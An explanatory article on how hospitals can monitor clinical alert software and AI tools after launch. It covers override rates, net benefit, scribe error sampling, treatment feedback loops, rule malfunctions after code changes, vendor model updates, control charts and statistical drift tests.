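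It is harder than it seems to establish whether an alert leads to a helpful action. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the time the heart takes to contract and recover with each beat. Many common drugs lengthen it, and a very long interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied 154 patients on a geriatric ward and an orthopaedic ward at Geneva University Hospitals. The software there uses fixed rules, not AI. It gives each drug 0 to 3 points and interrupts the prescriber when a patient's total reaches 4.

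Within seven days of the first alert, 138 of the 154 patients (90%) had an ECG, a change of treatment or both, but the alert may not have prompted many of these actions. Clinicians changed the drugs of only 3 patients (2%). Just 5 of the ECGs had QT risk listed as the reason, and 66 had no reason listed. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these mostly elderly patients would have had an ECG without the alert.

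The 2% may not be a failure. In all three patients, an ECG after the alert had shown a dangerously long interval, between 506 and 563 milliseconds. If an ECG is normal, leaving the drugs unchanged may be right. Simona and colleagues still see missed opportunities, because many alerts involved drugs with safer alternatives. They describe their sample as patients whose prescribers had overridden the alert, so the 2% may leave out prescribers who cancelled an order immediately.

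The clearest fault was that the score counted drugs prescribed for use as needed, even when nobody had given them to the patient. If the score had left out as-needed drugs, 72 of the 154 alerts (47%) would not have appeared. Simona and colleagues suggest ignoring as-needed drugs that nobody has given in the past 24 hours, a change a hospital could make without replacing the tool.

### Counting clicks and actions

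Reviewers often start with acceptance and override rates, because the software records them automatically. A member of the information systems team told Khan and Schnipper that an alert is really good if users accept it even 20% of the time, and earlier research found that clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. Khan and Schnipper also cite a health system where 53,106 inpatient pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is less than five seconds each, which is hardly long enough to think about an alert.

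A low acceptance rate may mean that alerts are wrong, that they come too late, or that clinicians deal with the problem another way. In Geneva, the prescribers overrode the alerts, but most of the patients still had an ECG. A high rate can also mislead, because a click on "accept" may change nothing. One Boston clinician described alerts that prompt users to acknowledge a problem but don't take them to the order that would fix it. Close agreement between users and a risk score may reflect overreliance (automation bias), according to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026).

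Some systems let users give a reason for overriding an alert, such as "not relevant". These responses are most helpful when they cluster around one drug, ward or type of patient, because reviewers then know where to look. Percentages based on them mean little, because the overrides without a reason may be different. Suppose users override an alert 300 times and give a reason 60 times, of which 45 are "not relevant". The share of irrelevant alerts among the 300 could be from 15% to 95%, depending on the 240 overrides with no reason. Hurried users may also pick whichever reason closes the box fastest, so a reviewer should check some of the responses against the patients' charts.

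How often clinicians act after an alert is a better measure of usefulness, but it needs to be compared with how often they act for similar patients without one. If 90% of patients with an alert have an ECG within a week, and so do 85% of similar patients without one, the alert accounts for only about 5 percentage points. One way to find similar patients is to use those just above and just below the alert threshold, as in Stanford's comparison.

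Comparing prompt responses with slow ones is less reliable. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) cites an older five-hospital study of another sepsis tool, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. But the clinicians chose which alerts to answer quickly, and may have answered fastest for the patients who were easiest to help.

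### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alerts on a single scale:

Net benefit = (true alerts ÷ N) − (false alerts ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which staff would consider a patient worth checking. If they would accept three false alerts to find one true case, p is 25% and p ÷ (1 − p) is one-third, so each false alert cancels a third of a true alert.

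With 100 cases, the imaginary tool has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.090 × ⅓ = 0.05, equivalent to finding 50 cases in 1,000 patients with no false alerts. With 40 cases, its net benefit is 0.032 − 0.096 × ⅓ = 0. By this measure, the hospital would do as well without the tool, even though the tool still finds 32 of the 40 cases. Net benefit reaches zero when PPV falls to p.

The result depends on how many false alerts staff would accept per true case, and people on the same ward may disagree about that. Staff who would accept nine would set p at 10%, and for them the tool would still be worth about 21 cases in 1,000 patients. The formula also counts every true alert in full, even one that comes after treatment has started, so the reviewer should first remove late alerts from the count of true ones.

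### Drafts, edits and errors

For generative tools, reviewers can measure how many drafts people use, how much they edit them, and how many errors an independent reader finds in a sample.

Software logs can easily record use and edits, but both figures are easy to misread. A nurse might open a drafted reply to a patient, delete it and type a new one, and a crude log would count the draft as used. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to safety. Removing "Advice: continue chemotherapy" from the Amsterdam scribe's draft would change three words, less than 1% of a 400-word note, while a doctor who prefers a different style might rewrite 30% of a draft that contains no errors. A decline in edits over time is ambiguous too, like a falling override rate.

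Sampling for errors takes more work, because the reader needs the recording or transcript of the visit to find omissions. The reader can compare it with both the draft and the signed version, and write down whether each error is a mistake, an invention or an omission, how much harm it could do, and whether the doctor corrected it. Small samples offer limited reassurance, since the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3% even if the reader finds none in 100 notes.

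*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling error reports from tools that use the same language model for similar work. In the paper's example, a hospital uses one model to write summaries of hospital stays, visit notes and discharge instructions, and each tool occasionally leaves something out. The hospital notices only after combining the reports that omissions occur when the input is too long. It can then fix the problem for all three tools at once.

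Pooling results across tools could make a shared problem easier to detect. Suppose 1% of outputs normally omit something important, and a reader finds 3 omissions in 100 outputs from each of the three tools. Chance alone would produce 3 or more omissions in 100 outputs from a single tool about one time in 12, but 9 or more in the pooled 300 outputs less than one time in 200.

Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and pass doubtful ones to human readers. That would cover far more text than people could read, but the screening model will make mistakes, so the readers should also check some of the outputs it lets through.

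No hospital can measure everything. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes how a panel that included clinicians and data scientists rated possible measures for UCSF's AI scribe from 1 to 9. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude important measures that are hard to collect, and comparing notes with recordings may well be one of them.

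### When a good tool looks wrong

Every measure of accuracy so far uses the outcome to judge whether an alert was right, but treatment can change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model warning that a patient with sepsis is about to develop low blood pressure. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays stable, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

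The tool that correctly flags 80 of 100 cases among 1,000 patients and raises 90 false alerts has a PPV of 47% and a sensitivity of 80%. If staff treat every flagged patient and prevent half of the 80 events, the records will show 40 events among 170 flagged patients. Measured PPV then falls to 24%, and measured sensitivity falls to 67% (40 of the 60 remaining events). If treatment worked every time, measured PPV would be zero. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found a larger effect in a simulation. When their tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured PPV was off by about 65% of its true value, though the model's real accuracy had not changed.

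A PPV of 24% is almost the same as the 25% that resulted when cases fell from 100 to 40. A reviewer can't tell from the PPV alone whether the alerts have lost half their value or have just saved 40 people from harm. The event rate among patients the tool did not flag can help distinguish the two. If the condition has become rarer, this rate falls too, from 2.4% (20 of 830) to 0.9% (8 of 872). If treatment is working, it stays at 2.4%. Ansari and colleagues show mathematically that treatment leaves this rate unchanged as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts. The rate is an unreliable guide if clinicians also act on scores below the threshold.

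A tool can also harm patients while its measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. It now uses a survival model to give radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who no longer get it are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner without it, which fits the model's predictions, so its AUC rises.

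van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the actual outcomes both before and after launch, it has made no useful difference to treatment. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Their proof covers a simplified case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but the reasoning is a good antidote to the idea that stable accuracy is always reassuring.

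Sepsis tools are also hard to evaluate because a patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but recorded sepsis rates stayed level after the new version's launch, so the effect was probably small in their study.

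### Seeing past the treatment

The most direct solution is to withhold the tool's outputs for a random group of patients while the software continues to score them. Alerts that clinicians never see can't change patients' outcomes. If the hospital held out 10% of the 1,000 patients, the tool would flag about 17 of them, and about 8 of those would have the event, which gives the true PPV of 47%. With so few patients, the estimate could range from 26% to 69%, so the hospital would have to continue for much longer.

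Holding out a group also raises an ethical problem. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding a tool may put patients at risk once it is part of normal care. A held-out group is easiest to defend while some wards in a hospital don't have the tool yet. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the tool to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. That would show whether the tool helps patients, which matters more than whether its PPV is still 47%.

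Randomisation doesn't always reveal a fault sooner. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a readmission tool whose users could book an early follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Randomised data exposed a fault sooner when the fault affected predictions for patients with an appointment, who were the smaller group in ordinary care, but later when it affected predictions for patients without one. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment was erratic and, in some simulations, among the slowest to raise an alarm.

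Causal adjustment means estimating what would have happened without the tool. In the method that Ansari and colleagues propose, the reviewer estimates how much the treatment changes the risk of the patients who receive it, and multiplies this by the share of patients treated. Doing this for the periods before and after go-live, and subtracting the earlier result from the later one, gives the tool's effect on the overall event rate. Then:

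True PPV = measured PPV − (tool's effect on the event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the tool flagged 17% of patients and prevented 40 events in 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.04. The true PPV is therefore 0.235 + (0.04 ÷ 0.17), or 47%.

The method worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, sometimes for reasons that aren't in the record, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for all of these reasons. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit a frequently updated score like Stanford's.

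Most hospitals will find it more realistic to measure process than outcomes. For a sepsis tool, a reviewer might track the time from alert to antibiotics, and for a readmission tool, the share of flagged patients who had a follow-up visit within five days. Successful treatment doesn't distort these measures. But at the Geneva hospital, 90% of patients got an ECG or a change of treatment within a week, and that figure showed almost nothing about whether their prescriptions had become safer. It is better to measure the step closest to the benefit. For a QT alert, that means counting how many patients with a long interval on their ECG had their drugs changed.

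## What has changed that nobody accounted for?

A tool can also fail because someone in another department or company has changed something it depends on. The most detailed accounts of such failures are about older alerts that follow fixed rules. Investigators can sometimes trace a fault in these alerts to a single edit, which is much harder with an AI model.

### Four malfunctions at one hospital

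*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which then used an EHR it had built itself. One failure involved an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no thyroid result from the past year. Adam Wright discovered the failure by accident in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the alert to other researchers and it did not appear for several test patients.

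The EHR's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody had updated the alert, which still searched for 40. The fault stayed hidden for more than three years because its effects built up slowly. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but they wouldn't have triggered the alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts began to fall only after that, as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and patients with the new code took their place. Clinicians were unlikely to notice, because a doctor who sees no reminder has no reason to think one is missing.

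To estimate how many alerts were missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the daily alert counts from before and after the fault, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but only 23,519 appeared, which is 9,774 (29%) fewer. Fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder, because the same patient can trigger an alert many times.

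The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found another unnoticed failure. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate log, but the log showed no change to this alert since 2006. The EHR also kept an automatic log, but a software fault had scrambled the history. Old backup tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one for sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated the incomplete conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. An analyst may have opened the wrong rule. Using a model, the team estimated that 176,708 alerts failed to appear over 850 days.

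The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users noticed at once. During a software upgrade, programmers tidied the code behind the reminders without meaning to change what it did. The EHR then recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. While the fault lasted, 1.24 million reminders appeared across the system, instead of the expected 381,000.

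The last fault involved an alert that recommends aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease. The alert relied on a separate service to identify these drugs. After a server restart, the service identified none, so the alert appeared even for patients already taking aspirin. It appeared 94,343 times in 19 days, nearly four times the expected number. Users complained almost immediately, but the technical teams took weeks to find the cause and fix it.

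### Silent failures and noisy ones

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one or more a year. Eighteen had traced malfunctions to EHR upgrades, and 18 to changes in codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only 9 had found any through ongoing tests. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows that the Boston hospital was not unusual, but it can't be used to estimate how common malfunctions are.

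Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018). In 37 cases the alert had never worked properly, and better testing before launch might have caught the fault. The other 31 alerts worked at first and then failed. New codes or terms caused 10 of the 68 malfunctions, and defects in the EHR software, which mostly appeared during upgrades, caused another 10. Users reported 37 of the 68, and reviews of alert counts found 17.

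Alerts appeared when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to appear when they should have in 18. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because users rarely report an alert they haven't seen. At one hospital, an outside service that advised doctors on whether a scan was appropriate lost its connection to the EHR for four days. Its alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none. Wright and colleagues report that nobody complained, and automated monitoring caught the failure.

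Sometimes a tool breaks even though nobody at the hospital has edited anything. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that recommended quit-smoking medication for smokers who weren't already taking any. The alert's list of these medications included varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the EHR automatically added it to the list. The alert then skipped smokers who used the spray for their eyes, because they appeared to be taking medication to quit. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

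### Which causes carry over to AI

All four causes in Boston can also affect AI tools, because these tools use the same records and run on the same systems.

| Change | What happened to the alert | What could happen to an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| New internal code | It missed new patients | The model treats a drug or test result as absent |
| Accidental edit | It stopped | A wrong threshold, patient filter or instruction takes effect |
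| EHR upgrade | It appeared for the wrong patients | Data arrive late, in the wrong field or not at all |
| Fault in an outside service | It appeared for too many patients | A data feed or the vendor's model fails |

This kind of failure may be harder to notice in an AI tool than in a simple rule. A rule that can't find its code often produces no alerts, and a sudden drop to zero is easy to see on a graph. Many predictive models instead replace the missing value with a typical one and still produce a score. Suppose a high lactate result adds 12 points to a deterioration score, and the laboratory gives the test a new code that the model doesn't recognize. A patient who should score 70 now scores 58, below the alert threshold of 65. Patients with very abnormal vital signs still cross the threshold, so alerts continue, but the tool misses some patients whose lactate result would have put them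 over it.

A change of units can be just as misleading. The 2018 collection describes an EHR that switched its stored weights from pounds to kilograms. A model that expected pounds would read an 80-kilogram adult's weight as 80 pounds, or about 36 kilograms.

Even when users do report a problem, managers may doubt that an upgrade caused it. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes a case at Parkview Health, a US system of 11 hospitals. When a nurse scans a barcode, the EHR sends the prescribed settings to an infusion pump, and the nurse checks and accepts them. Staff reported that the infusion rate had suddenly stopped filling in. Suggestions that recent upgrades to the pharmacy system and the EHR might be responsible were at first dismissed. Then the pump data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared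 with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. That is more than 40 times the earlier weekly rate. The investigation confirmed that the upgrades were the cause, and the team tested a fix before releasing it. The pumps don't use AI, but a score that depends on several linked systems could fail in the same way.

### New scanners and different patients

AI models learn patterns from particular equipment and patients, so they are also sensitive to changes that a fixed rule would ignore. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that researchers most often attribute worsening performance in imaging tools to subtle changes in the input, such as new scanning protocols, different image processing, or added or replaced devices.

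An average can hide this kind of damage. If a tool finds 90% of brain bleeds on each of nine scanners but only 50% on a new tenth one, and each scanner images the same number of bleeds, the tool's overall sensitivity is 86%. A reviewer who looks only at the hospital total might dismiss the 4-point fall as chance, even though the tool is five times as likely to miss a bleed on the new scanner.

The COVID-19 pandemic is an example of a sudden change in patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. Between three weeks before and three weeks after that case, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Had it stayed at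 9%, daily alerts would have fallen to about 620.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so some or all of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts can disrupt overstretched staff, and a response plan designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

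A gradual change in patients or care can make a model's predicted risks wrong even while it still ranks patients well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. If a model predicts a 20% risk for patients whose risk has fallen to 10%, many of them may cross an alert threshold unnecessarily, even though the AUC, which measures ranking, hasn't changed.

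### When the vendor changes the model

An update can suddenly change a tool's outputs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines a known update to the model behind an AI scribe in UCSF's rheumatology department. It compares draft notes and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after the update. The new drafts were more concise and were structured differently. Doctors spent less effort reorganising them and removing irrelevant material, and many reported that the notes were better and gave more precise information about medication.

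This update seems to have been a good one, but it shows why a reviewer needs to know when a change happened. Without the date, a reviewer might have taken the fall in edits as a sign of automation bias. The old baseline for edits would also no longer be a fair comparison. Zhou and colleagues say that scribe updates are often unannounced and that vendors give little information about how updates affect drafts and editing.

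Some products don't show which version is running. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations and found at least one verified error in 31% of the 565 notes. None of the three products gave a version number, so the researchers could label the notes only by date, with most collected in August 2026 and the rest in June. Without a version number, a hospital can't be sure that a vendor's test results apply to the product its doctors are using now.

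Hospitals also build tools on general-purpose language models that another company hosts. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which is not specific to healthcare, describes how a provider can replace such a model without changing the address other software uses to reach it. Release notes rarely list what the new version does worse. A model can improve on average and still get worse at one task. For example, an update that shortens summaries might remove repetition but also leave out a drug allergy. Guan and colleagues describe a similar risk in predictive models, which can lose some of their ability to recognise rare diseases when they are retrained on recent patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

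### Linking each change to the tools it affects

Hospitals often announce internal changes, but the notice may not reach anyone who understands what the change will affect. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016) examined 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University, which uses a commercial EHR. One alert reminded staff to record the height of patients with blood cancers, because height helps determine the dose of many chemotherapy drugs. It stopped in March 2014 after the hospital deactivated the department it applied to in the EHR. Departments in the EHR exist mainly for scheduling and billing, so one can disappear without any visible change in the clinic. Staff had posted a notice of the deactivation, but the hospital issued more than 200 such notices a month, and each analyst had to work out which ones mattered.

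A useful change log therefore links each change to the tools it could affect. At go-live, the tool owner lists everything the tool depends on, including data codes, units, equipment, departments, outside services and the model version. When someone proposes a change, the software searches those lists and notifies the owners of the tools it could affect. The table shows example entries.

| Change | Who knows first | Tools it may affect | Check |
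|---|---|---|---|
| New lactate analyser | Laboratory | Sepsis and deterioration scores | Run the same samples on both analysers |
| New drug code | Pharmacy | Drug alerts, readmission score | Order the drug for a test patient |
| New CT scanner | Radiology | Brain-bleed triage | Compare accuracy by scanner |
| Closed department | Administration | Tools restricted to certain clinics | Count outputs by clinic |
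| New scribe model | Vendor | Visit notes | Repeat a set of test consultations |

The hospital can fill in the vendor row only if the vendor reports its changes, which depends on the contract. The log also needs to cover changes that should happen but might not. In Oregon, analysts switched off a flu vaccination alert after each season and had to switch it back on the following autumn. In two years they failed to do so because the person responsible was on leave. A dated reminder to a second person would probably have prevented this.

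Where possible, the software should record changes automatically, because people forget to. But Boston's automatic log was faulty, so someone should occasionally make a harmless edit and check that it appears in the log. The log should also keep old versions of each rule. The Oregon EHR overwrote them, which made past failures much harder to explain.

### Testing after an upgrade

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. For an alert or a risk score, analysts can create imaginary patients, record the correct output for each, and run them through the tool before and after every upgrade. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both existing and new alerts in the live system, and having someone other than the builder do it. Testing only in a separate copy of the EHR isn't enough, because the copy may differ from the live system. In the 2018 collection, seven malfunctions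 arose when staff moved alerts from one computing environment to another.

A test patient set up before November 2009 would have carried amiodarone's old code and passed every test, even while the alert was failing for new patients. Testers should therefore also place a new order for the drug, as a doctor would, and check whether the alert appears.

For a scribe, the equivalent is a set of recorded consultations, each with a list of facts that the note must contain. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes grouping such tests by type of risk and holding back an update if it fails any group's threshold. A hospital can do this only if it can try the new version before clinicians use it with patients. Otherwise, it can run the tests on a schedule and look for a sudden change in the results.

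The set of test consultations must be fairly large. If an update causes the scribe to omit an allergy from 5% of notes, there is a 36% chance that 20 test consultations will show no such omission. With 60, the chance is about 5%. Running each consultation several times also helps, because language models can give different answers to the same question. In one test that Guan and colleagues cite, researchers gave the now outdated GPT-4 the same radiology exam several months apart, and it changed its answer to 25.5% of the questions. It is hard to say how much of this came from changes to the model without knowing how often its answers varied on a single day.

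If a second language model grades the notes, a change in the grader can look like a change in the scribe. This effect can be large. When Fox and colleagues had an AI model review the same possible errors under two instructions, with everything else the same, it confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) suggests having the grader regularly reassess a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged. Clinicians should also review fresh cases, because a grader that handles the old ones consistently may still make mistakes on current patients.

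### Control charts

No change log will be complete, so hospitals also need ways to detect changes that nobody reported. One way is a control chart, which plots a count over time with a line at the average and limits that show how much the count normally varies by chance. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the count's standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is about the square root of the average.

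Suppose a tool produces an average of 36 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 6. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are 18 and 54. Then a laboratory test gets a new code, and the average falls to about 25. The daily count is still within the limits on most days, and it falls below 18 only about one day in 16.

A second rule catches the fault sooner by flagging eight days in a row on the same side of the average. At 25 alerts a day, nearly every count is below the average of 36, so there is more than an 80% chance that the first eight days will all be below it. Kassakian also used a rule that flags two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side. Here that means two days out of three below 24, which has about a 70% chance of happening within a week of the fault.

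Each extra rule also adds false alarms. If a count is equally likely to be above or below the average, a run of eight on one side will occur by chance about once every 255 days. That is tolerable for one tool, but a hospital with 30 tools would have a false alarm from this rule alone every eight or nine days.

The reviewer must also allow for ordinary patterns. If a clinic closes at weekends, weekdays need their own chart. If patient numbers vary greatly, plotting alerts per 100 patients is better than plotting a simple count, which would have understated the change during the pandemic. The average should come from a fixed baseline period. If the reviewer recalculates it every month, a slow decline like the one in Boston will pull the average down, and the chart may never show anything unusual.

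Kassakian tested control charts on five and a half years of data from Oregon. The charts worked for 154 of the 226 alerts, but the others had no period stable enough to be a baseline. The charts detected 18 of the 19 unusual patterns that an expert had spotted on graphs, a sensitivity of 95%. But they flagged 62 alerts in total, so their positive predictive value was 29%.

Those figures compare the charts with an expert's judgment rather than with confirmed malfunctions. The expert identified 21 unusual patterns, including two the charts couldn't handle. Investigators confirmed that four were malfunctions and found that eight reflected deliberate changes, but they couldn't explain the other nine, some of which were years old. Kassakian thinks the causes would have been much easier to find soon after the event, which is a good reason to check the charts regularly.

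Control charts suit counts, but a change in a scribe's writing may not show up in any count the hospital chose in advance. A method Zhou and colleagues tested at UCSF looks for unexpected differences. The software analyzes the notes so far, generates possible changes, and places an imaginary bet that the next note will show the same difference from a reference set of 30 earlier notes. Its winnings grow if these predictions keep proving right, and it raises an alarm when they pass a set amount. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy should win on average, so the set amount controls how often false alarms occur.

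These flexible monitors detected the rheumatology update faster than monitors that tracked a fixed measure. But the researchers already knew about the update, so the method still needs to be tested on changes that nobody knows about. It also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index measures how much the distribution of an input has changed. The reviewer divides the input into categories and compares each category's share of patients at baseline with its share now:

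Index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a laboratory value used to be missing for 5% of patients and is now missing for 20%.

| | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 × ln(4) = 0.208 |
| Present | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 × ln(0.842) = 0.026 |
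| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.234 |

The index is about 0.23. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring classes values below 0.1 as a small change and above 0.25 as a large one. By that rule, this is only a moderate change, even though four times as many patients now lack the result. The rule doesn't reflect how much the model relies on that result, so a hospital should set stricter limits for the most important inputs.

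The index is also unreliable in small samples. With ten categories and 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. Using fewer categories or waiting for more patients reduces this noise. If a category is empty in either period, the index can't be calculated until the reviewer merges that category with another.

### Two separate tests

A change in the inputs doesn't prove that a tool has become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate hypothesis tests for data changes and for worse performance. A hypothesis test measures how surprising the results would be if a starting assumption were true. The proposal covers only predictive tools. The paper cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug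 Administration (FDA) had plans for monitoring after launch.

The test for a data change starts from the assumption that current patients' data have the same distribution as the baseline data. The performance test starts from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than an agreed margin:

Baseline performance − current performance ≤ margin

If the results would be very unlikely under that assumption, the reviewer concludes that the fall exceeds the margin. Treating the two questions separately helps explain what happened.

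| | Performance has held up | Performance has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs look the same | No sign of a problem | New guidelines may have changed who counts as having the disease |
| Inputs have changed | Patients may be younger, but the model works equally well for them | An important laboratory value may be missing |

Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for changes in the data first, then checking performance, and then identifying the affected patients. But testing only the inputs will miss cases where the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Detecting those cases requires data on patients' outcomes, so a hospital shouldn't wait for the inputs to change before it checks performance.

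Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which guards against slow decline. Suppose sensitivity was 80% at go-live and falls by 4 points a year. If each annual review allows a 5-point fall from the previous year, the tool passes every time, although its sensitivity is only 68% after three years. A minimum of 70%, or a comparison with the original baseline, would expose the decline.

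### Late outcomes, small samples and false alarms

Performance tests depend on outcome labels, which record what happened to each patient and often arrive late. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days needs at least 30 days of follow-up. For an imaging tool, an expert may have to reread the scans, which is expensive. Dolin and colleagues suggest using earlier or cheaper substitutes, such as 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones, or choosing the most informative cases for experts to label. But substitutes can become unreliable too, for example if billing codes change. The tool may also have changed the outcomes, as with successful sepsis treatment.

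Small samples make a fall in sensitivity hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 230 patients with the condition in each period. This assumes a test that looks only for a fall and has a 5% false alarm rate. A ward with 20 such patients a month would take nearly a year to see that many. To show that the fall is more than 5 points, the hospital would need about 900 in each period. The decline might be obvious much earlier in one group of patients, but that group would have even fewer patients to test.

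The performance test also assumes that performance has not declined unless the data show otherwise. With only 30 patients, it will usually find no significant decline, even if there is one. A report of "no significant change" should therefore include the range of values consistent with the data. To show that a tool still works well enough, the reviewer can instead assume that performance has fallen by at least the margin, and require evidence that the fall is smaller. This standard is safer for a high-risk tool, but few small hospitals could meet it quickly.

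Tests of inputs have the opposite problem, because they use so much data that trivial differences can be statistically significant. With 50,000 patients in each period, a rise in average age from 64.0 to 64.3 would usually be significant, though it would hardly affect most models. The reviewer should decide in advance how large a change would matter.

Running many tests also produces many false alarms. If a hospital checks 10 inputs for each of 20 tools every month, it runs 200 tests. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 10 will raise an alarm each month even if nothing has changed. A stricter rate of 0.025% would reduce this to about one false alarm every 20 months, but real faults would take longer to detect. A good change log helps by narrowing the search. If it shows that the laboratory replaced its lactate analyser on 3 March, the reviewer can compare results from before and after that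 date with a single test instead of searching through 200.

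## What user confusion reveals

Change logs and control charts cover only what someone thought to list or count. Users see each output beside the patient it describes, so they can notice faults nobody planned for. They often first raise these faults as questions.

The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a case that didn't involve AI. At about 10 p.m. one Sunday, a nurse told her unit director that her pager, which had worked at 7 p.m., was receiving no alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. Test pages to the unit's other pagers failed too. The fault affected the whole hospital, but the nurse's complaint was the only one because no other unit had noticed. Engineers restored the alarms by 12:30 a.m.

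### Where confusion shows up

A reviewer can collect several signals of confusion, and each has a weakness.

| Signal | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk tickets | "The list is empty again" | Staff may ask a colleague instead |
| Feedback buttons | Thumbs-down on a summary | Most users never press them |
| Free-text override reasons | "Not my patient" | Hurried users may type anything |
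| Workarounds | Nurses copy scores onto paper | Staff rarely report a habit that suits them |
| Repeated training requests | A ward asks for a third session | The cause may be staff turnover |
| Teams using one tool differently | One team treats red as an order, another as a hint | Nobody sees it without comparing teams |

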